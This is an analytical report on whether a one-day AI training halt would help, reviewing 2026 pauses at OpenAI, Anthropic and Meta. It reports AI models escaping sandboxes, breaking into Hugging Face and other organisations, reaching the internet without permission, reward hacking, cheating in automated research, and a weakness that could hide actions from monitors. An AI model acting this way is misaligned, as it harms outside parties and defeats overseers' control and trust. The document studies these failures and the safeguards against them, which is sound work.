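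The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without, so there was no sign of a benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial can't rule out either a sizeable effect or no effect.

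This result is very different from what quick tests had suggested. The best models were already outperforming experts in several areas of biology on written benchmarks, which a computer can run in hours. That gap is the reason to run the slow test. More money could pay for more participants, but it would not make cells grow faster. The AI group reached the cell-growing goal about six days sooner than the other group, and even that difference is several times longer than a one-day halt.

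Analysis and writing then took longer than the experiment. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then, the models they had tested were no longer the newest. A company that waited for a trial like this before each release would wait most of a year each time, so companies decide without one, or with smaller studies. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one, though it said it was somewhat uncertain about this.

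Outside evaluation is slow because evaluators first have to get access and learn how the company works, so a company can't invite them in and expect a considered verdict within a day. METR's review of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks. Short outside tests can still find things the company has missed. One partner that tested Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, though Anthropic rated the incident as minor.

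Protecting model weights against theft also takes weeks at least. Engineers may have to change who can reach the weights, on which machines and through which software, and then check that legitimate work still runs. Anthropic said in its stock-market prospectus that it had put off a pretraining run for "more than a month" to strengthen this protection, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is sceptical of the delay. Engineers can remove unnecessary access rights in a day, which is worth doing but is a small part of the job.

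### Whether AI researchers can shorten the list

Retraining a model to remove a fault has been slow mainly because people have to keep thinking of methods, trying them and checking that the repair also works in new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this work. Chen and Kirchner did the research at Anthropic. The study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to tricks that bypass a model's safety training.

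For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. On each test the score was

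(result − result before training) / (perfect result − result before training),

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the fault is gone as far as the test can tell. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. A method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions was disqualified automatically.

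The agents made progress on all ten faults, and their best-scoring methods also helped on a test they had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each on a method of their own. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on each of these after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost roughly $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time at the study's rate.

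Chen and colleagues admit that the comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The people had to submit their idea without testing it, while the agents' result is the best of around 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. On the four faults where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model, the agents needed 8.6 hours, which would still fit into a day.

Repairing a frontier model took longer than a day. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. This time the agent had to fix all ten faults together, because fixing one can make another worse, and it could do so only by creating training data. In around 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.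 At the same speed, a 24-hour halt would allow about 20 attempts.

The study suggests that if a fault already has a good test, AI agents may find a candidate repair in hours for a small model and in days for a large one. They can't do this for a fault nobody has thought to test for, because they have no test to guide them, or for one that appears only after days of work, because they must wait days for each result. People also have to watch the agents. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

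Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that kind of training would resume the morning after a one-day shutdown. Because a repaired model is a new model, the team would also have to repeat the tests it ran on the old one.

### A timetable for 24 hours

A company that started preparing on the day itself would waste much of it. Anthropic learned from its own 24 hours that it should have tried out the tests on an earlier checkpoint first. A 24-hour halt gives each person about one working day, so tests that need human judgement have to produce material for staff to read early on. The timetable below assumes that preparation is complete and that the work covers one new model.

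| Hour | Work | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Stop the listed jobs, withdraw agents' access, time each step of the chain of command | Finished |
| 1–4 | Watch the network for unexpected traffic; test isolation and permissions | Finished for known machines |
| 2–12 | Run automated tests of abilities and behaviour; replay a week of internal requests | Finished |
| 4–10 | Replace the keys that agents can reach; remove unnecessary access | Finished for known keys, begun for the rest |
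| 4–20 | Have experts probe the model and read flagged transcripts | Begun, with the most alarming cases read |
| 6–22 | Let AI agents look for a repair to one fault that already has a test | Begun, perhaps with a candidate |
| 8–20 | Correct one known flaw in a misuse classifier | Begun, finished if the flaw is simple |
| 20–22 | Combine the results into one recommendation | Finished |
| 22–24 | Prepare the restart and check the saved files | Finished |
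| Left out | Agent tasks lasting several days, human trials, outside review, full retraining, thorough protection of weights | Not begun |

The recommendation at hour 22 fits awkwardly into the plan because the one-day shutdown has no restart condition, so training resumes at hour 24 whatever the tests have found. In Anthropic's review, the recommendation had a purpose because staff could not use the model as an agent until the research leaders had seen the results. A company that found something serious during the shutdown could choose to stay stopped, but it would be doing so alone. It could also use the recommendation for a narrower question, such as whether its staff may use the new model.

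The first hours may be the most valuable. Engineers would learn how long it actually takes to stop and which machines keep communicating with outside networks when they shouldn't. These findings need little interpretation, and a company could fix much of what it found the same day.

### Whether the tests need a halt at all

Nearly everything in the timetable could happen while training continues, because the testers work on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that further training doesn't change. Laboratories run tests like these all year. Anthropic's 24-hour review held back one model, only from agentic use, and didn't require any other research to stop. The AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues needed one chip per attempt for most of their work.

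Most tests aren't limited by computing power, which weakens the argument that a halt would help by freeing it. A few thousand audit sessions are a tiny load for a company with 200,000 chips. The exception is the search for very rare behaviour, which might justify over a million sessions, but a company could run these without a halt. In the example above, 1.5 million one-hour sessions would take about a month on 1% of the cluster.

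Freeing staff is a better argument, because the slow tests are short of human judgement. Researchers who build training tasks know where a model could cheat on them, so they would be useful readers of strange transcripts, and during a one-day shutdown they would have nothing more urgent to do. But a large training run mostly proceeds without them, so a company could assign them to safety work for a day, or a day every month, without stopping the run. The halt would mainly ease the pressure to get back to their own projects, since a manager may find it easier to lend people out on a day when no rival is getting ahead.

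A halt helps testing by keeping the system from changing, but a 24-hour halt does so for only a day. In a training run with two months to go, the results would soon be out of date, because a test result describes one version of a model and companies save many versions during training. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions than the one Anthropic finally offered to others. A company that tests only the final version may therefore miss the one that caused harm. Testing at regular intervals, and before staff get access to each new version, addresses this better than a one-day halt.

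The case for a halt is stronger for testing the systems around a model than for testing the model itself. Engineers can copy a checkpoint and test it while normal work continues, but they can't easily copy a company's whole network, with all its permissions, half-forgotten accounts and jobs that start other jobs. On a normal day, thousands of legitimate connections hide the few that shouldn't exist. When training and research agents have stopped and the safety tests run elsewhere, a machine that still sends data out is easy to spot.

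This test doesn't need a whole day or the participation of rivals. A company could stop everything except its public services for three or four hours, on a date it chooses, and check what is still running. Stopping one cluster at a time would cost less, but an agent with access to several clusters might then keep running on another.

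## Pauses that AI companies made after incidents in 2026

When AI companies paused work after incidents in 2026, they usually needed much longer than a day. The shortest pause with known dates lasted 11 days. Most of the incidents involved sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep the code a model runs from affecting anything outside. Models got out of sandboxes or reached the internet from environments that should have had no connection to it, and the companies then had to find and close the gaps.

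### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI let staff use it on a small scale, under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then did things the company's tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on called for results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already copied the method into their own record attempts.

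OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. Engineers wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because individual steps had often looked harmless. Before restoring staff access, they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI does not mention an outside assessor, who might have rated that miss as more serious.

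OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted. When it published its account on 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. Replaying real failures is a sensible condition for restarting because everyone can compare what the model did before with what happens now. But it covers only failures that have already happened, and the next failure came from a different part of the company.

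### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a much worse failure. During an internal test, a combination of its models escaped from their sandbox through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay in the sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

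OpenAI paused different kinds of work for different lengths of time, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers fairly quickly provided a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If that hold began when the company disclosed the breach, it lasted 38 days.

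There were also reasons for these stops besides the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra, which had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes a broader reason from OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, who said the company had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were getting ahead of safety and alignment.

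Much of the repair work went into monitoring the models. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and should pause the activity if they can't. A dangerous action could continue for an hour after the system first detects it, about as long as the long-running model took to get out of its sandbox.

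This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. If a company had to run both on a fixed supply of chips, the monitored work would slow to 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its former speed, losing one day in every six. After 12 weeks, the monitoring would have set that work back by as much as the two-week pause. In practice, OpenAI can add chips, and inference is only part of its research computing, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, comparing pauses by their length can miss this kind of slowdown.

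Engineers also tightened the isolation between jobs, so that breaking into one service should not be enough to give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's investigation of the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That is close to the estimated cost of leaving 200,000 chips idle for a day.

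Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted results from smaller ones, more evidence of alignment and new security requirements in place. It set these conditions and decided when it had met them. Its most relevant published result comes from a test modelled on the breach, in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried this in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but zero attempts in, for example, 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, at 95% confidence.

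### The September halt

OpenAI paused work again about three weeks after it restarted the large run. A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet from a training environment that should have been offline, and had contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI says it contained the incident. The company halted training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in August.

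OpenAI resumed RL and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

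After the July breach, OpenAI had removed some of the connections that a model might use to reach the internet but kept others for logging, measurements and authentication. Business Standard reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service behind the remaining connections. OpenAI's two weeks of hardening in August had not been enough to find them.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, and this part of the work done during the halt therefore also benefited people outside OpenAI.

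OpenAI patched what the agents found and improved its monitoring. It also decided to train frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online. Requiring safeguards is more cautious than requiring a finding that the models are safe, because safeguards are meant to work even if the models are unsafe. This condition is also easier to check, at least in principle, because an inspector could test a network connection more easily than a model's intentions.

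However, no outsider appears to have checked it before the restart. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, as The Straits Times notes.

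### Two releases held back

During the September halt, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its scope and called it its most aligned model to date. The newer version may have been worse at this, or OpenAI may have tested it harder after September.

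Meta also delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, CEO Mark Zuckerberg said in September, according to ETV Bharat. He implied, however, that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Muse was the model that had hacked another company after a misconfigured test, and that incident may have contributed to the delay.

Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of the model and from mistakes it makes when customers use it, but the company can still train the model and use it internally. Most of the incidents of 2026 happened inside companies or in tests of unreleased models, so delaying a release would not have prevented them.

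### Anthropic's pauses before and after July

Anthropic had interrupted its work twice earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview and restarted from an older checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had shown signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing the task. For example, it earned a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

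In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments (the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning) for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and in a fraction of runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix as faulty. Each of these had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used again. Anthropic doesn't say that it stopped training during the freeze.

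Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This is probably the clearest restart condition in any of these cases, because Anthropic set the criteria in advance and applied them team by team.

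On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own evaluations. It found that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. His office complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own".

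Anthropic paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks. During this time it built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly getting internet access, and blocks the action before it happens. It also moved high-risk tests to better sandboxes. A scan of recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

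The evaluators had to accept new rules before they could resume. Under these rules, they should normally test without internet access, confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and monitor the model in real time. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. In the July cases, Anthropic's models were told that they had no access when they did, which may have made them doubt that the systems they attacked were real.

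By 31 August both kinds of evaluation and most of the RL were running again, but some environments were still awaiting human review or an improved classifier. Axios reported that Anthropic had said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Two weeks later it became the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause in training, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic paused only part of the training. But Anthropic had probably already stopped the part of its RL that it paused for several weeks when it made the first statement, and outsiders had no way of knowing.

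### When a government holds a model back

The US government also held back models in 2026. Export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. At first, only users the government selected could try the preview, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

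A company has to obey an export control even if it disagrees about the danger. In theory it can refuse a request, but it may not want to annoy a government that could then order it to comply. By contrast, when OpenAI decided to delay Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

After a voluntary pause, the company decides when its repairs are good enough to restart, but after a government stop, officials decide. Fixing the model may not be enough for them if their concern is who will use it. Government control takes the decision away from people who lose money every day the model is unavailable, but the decision may then depend on politics or on officials who know less about the model than its developers do.

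The GPT-5.6 request limited which customers could use a finished model, but did not affect what OpenAI did with its models in its own tests. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of those tests in the same month as the broad release. Neither of the two measures restricted internal testing or training, or made every company under a government's authority stop at once, though a government could in theory do both.

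### How long repairs take

Stopping the dangerous activity took little time. AISI ended its runs within an hour of noticing a problem, and OpenAI stopped the riskiest inference immediately after the Hugging Face incident. Companies spent most of their pauses deciding what could safely restart, which they often had to do one job or training environment at a time.

Some work stayed paused after the announced periods ended. On 18 August, after the two-week pause in RL had ended, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra jobs waiting to move to more secure systems. It was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. When a company announces that a pause has ended, it usually means that the most important work has resumed.

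The September halt was shorter than the one before it, even though it covered more. OpenAI had already built much of the new monitoring and isolation by then, and AI agents did the searching. Cutting off internet access is also simpler than making a connection safe. Later repairs may therefore take less time, but one example is weak evidence.

Waiting for an outside check would have made most of the pauses longer. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended, according to Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. Independent assessors already working inside a company might be faster.

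If a company had stopped for only one day after one of these incidents, it could have fixed the flaw it knew about. In September, it would have fixed a configuration error but restarted with weaknesses still in almost every service that connected the training environments to the internet.

### Whether the failures came back

OpenAI's models got out of restricted environments at least three times between the spring and September, during internal use, during an evaluation and during training. Each time, the company's repairs concentrated on the kind of work that had just gone wrong, and the next failure came during a different kind. Similarly, Anthropic's security effort in April covered much of its infrastructure but missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which were the source of the July incidents.

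Some evidence suggests that the repairs reduced the damage, though. In July OpenAI's models broke into another company, while in September a model got limited internet access and reached a chatbot. The agents that attacked OpenAI's defences afterwards found many weaknesses but no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors, as would be expected if the August monitoring was working. The September model may also have been less persistent, or OpenAI may have been lucky.

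To test whether its models had improved, Anthropic recreated the main features of the most serious July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5, the model involved in the incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

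The April freeze may have prevented something worse. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it had found to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe. Training only on faulty environments is an extreme case, and the experiment can't show how much the freeze helped, but it suggests that checking environments carefully is a good use of a pause.

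A few months without known incidents after a pause are weak evidence that it worked, because companies can take a long time to notice incidents. Anthropic's first scan of 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity. OpenAI's wider review of past activity has led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

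The one-day shutdown would have stopped the training run that went wrong in September, but not the Hugging Face breach or the incidents at Anthropic, which happened in safety tests that the shutdown would leave running. After an incident like those in July, a company would also have to pause some of its safety work, at least until it had checked the sandboxes.

The table compares the pauses. It leaves out the February rollback and the reassignment of staff at Anthropic because neither stopped a particular kind of AI work for a set time.

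| Work stopped | Trigger | Length | Work done meanwhile | Restart condition | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | Faulty environments, accidental training on reasoning | About a month, from April | Rebuilt the system and tested environments | New certification of each repaired environment | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: internal use of long-running model | Sandbox escape and other unwanted actions | Not given, over before 20 July | New tests, training and session monitor | Replay of earlier failures | OpenAI |
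| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | Hugging Face breach, Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Stricter security and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations | New security requirements, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations | Claude's break-ins during tests | Not given, over by 31 August | Blocking classifier, rules for partners | Partners follow the rules | Anthropic |
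| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Same | Several weeks, longer for some | Classifier adapted for training | Classifier in place, human review for some | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool-using inference of top models | Model in training reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | AI agents attacked the defences, engineers patched them | Repairs made, no internet during training | OpenAI |
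| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its scope | No end date given | Not given | Not given | OpenAI |
| Meta: launch of Muse | Safety and security concerns | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic: access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export controls | Several weeks | Not given | Government decision | US government |
| OpenAI: broad release of GPT-5.6 | US government request | Until 9 July | Preview for selected users | Not given | Not given |

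## Planned delays and waiting periods before the next model

AI companies can also plan a pause before anything has gone wrong. A company may promise to stop if it finds a specified danger, or build a delay into its schedule. Anthropic has tried both, dropping its promise nine months before it announced the delay.

### The promise to stop

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities, even during training, each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a model turned out to need safeguards that Anthropic didn't have yet, the company would stop until it had them.

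Specialists call such a promise an if-then commitment. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared these commitments to the first version of a product. They were often vague and thinly justified, and he expected companies to revise them as they learned. He suggested that critics focus less on the missing rigour than on how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles its open questions.

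Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, and made any pause depend on having a significant lead. This fits its argument from June against pausing alone. Karnofsky had expected revisions, but this one removed the part of the commitment that could set Anthropic back the most. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Still, the old promise was never a strong guarantee, because Anthropic wrote it, judged whether its condition was met and was free to change it.

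OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had a different criticism of these policies, including his own company's. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote in September 2026 that they focused on the release of finished models, and that the industry now needs to look at what happens during development. OpenAI therefore prepares a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are under control, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

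### Six weeks before pretraining

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei said the delay was "at least six weeks". The model doesn't exist yet and Anthropic didn't interrupt any training run, although some headlines described the delay as a pause in the model's release.

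Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, out of the teams that build its models. A hundred people put in about 3,000 working days over six weeks, 30 times as many as in a one-day shutdown.

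Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive weights, is replacing outside software with its own, and is reviewing its training data. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its own models found many of them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay. The number is hard to interpret because a security issue can be anything from an outdated program to a way into the whole network.

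Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is a kind of restart condition, but it is much looser than the strict criteria its teams had to meet in the spring before returning to normal work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what "satisfied" means.

The six-week delay will probably slow capabilities progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research. In a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei says he expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland expects it to make up nearly all of that time. His group's model of AI progress gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If that is roughly right, stopping all capabilities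 work for one day would slow progress by a third to a half as much as the six-week delay. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much one large training run matters compared with everything else. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks is far more useful for that than a day.

Anthropic has also recently paused the general release of new, finished frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for them, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The limit on staff use may be more useful than the release pause, given where most of the incidents of 2026 happened.

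### The 14-day wait

In addition to the one-time pretraining delay, Anthropic has announced a rule for every new model that "advances the frontier". For the first 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt and can begin once the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment.

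Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could then increase substantially. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would happen without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to AI companies using models to write code that filters data or to speed up calculations on chips, as they have for years. The waiting period is meant to separate such routine help from a loop that runs by itself. Even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

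The proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as significant. If the waiting period starts when training ends, the law also has to cover checkpoints from before that date. Otherwise, a company could use a nearly finished model for research and call it unfinished.

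A 14-day wait would give testers enough time for the week of extra tests run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. A 60-day wait would cover the initial eight weeks of METR's investigation into Anthropic's incidents, and a 90-day wait would cover its 11-week review of the company's research. But a waiting period ends on a set date, whatever the testers have found. Amodei's separate proposal would address this by allowing the government to block the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk.

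### One model's calendar

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027, tests it for 24 hours as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and approves it for internal use on 2 March. Safety researchers can start using it that day. If capabilities researchers must wait one day after training ends, they can also start on 2 March, so the rule changes nothing. A 14-day wait would keep them on the previous model until 15 March, and a 60-day wait until 30 April.

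The effect of a waiting period depends on how soon the next model arrives. If the wait lasts *W* days and the company finishes a new model every *I* days, its capabilities researchers are on average *W* / *I* models behind the newest one.

| Waiting period | Capabilities research may begin | A new model every 120 days | Every 60 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 March | 0.01 models behind | 0.02 | 0.03 |
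| 14 days | 15 March | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 60 days | 30 April | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If researchers must wait 60 days before using a new model for capabilities research, they go without the newest model half the time when one arrives every 120 days. They are always two models behind when one arrives every 30 days. Anthropic may be closer to the faster pace, since METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, though some may not have advanced the frontier.

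A fixed wait also slows a company's progress more as AI speeds up its research, which is useful. In the extreme case, the company can't do any work on the next model until the newest one is available to help, so a wait of *W* days lengthens each cycle from *I* days to *I* + *W*. A 14-day wait would then reduce the pace to 90% of normal if models took 120 days each, and to 68% if they took 30. The real effect is smaller because the company can still use the previous model during the wait.

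Lifland used his group's model to estimate the effect. If every incremental improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They suggest that Anthropic's 14-day rule, if the company keeps to it, could slow progress several times as much as the six-week delay, which got more attention. Lifland would like a longer wait but also sees value in practising with a short one.

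### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not make AI safe.

Among authoritarian states, he worries mainly about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, for instance, and reuse methods that American companies have shown to work, so they would have less to copy if the American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power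 or on AI-run research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might even widen it.

That analysis is about slowing down. A complete stop lasting years would probably use up the lead, but a short pause wouldn't. Even if Chinese companies kept up their present speed with nothing new to copy, they would need about six months to catch up after the United States stopped entirely. So Amodei's argument has force against an indefinite pause by the United States alone, but very little against a pause of six weeks, let alone a day.

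Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely is harder to assess. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover in time to stop that he was wrong. Zvi would also like to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If China were the only problem, he should support one. Zvi suspects he would still refuse, in which case the other two reasons have to justify the refusal.

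### OpenAI's statement of the same day

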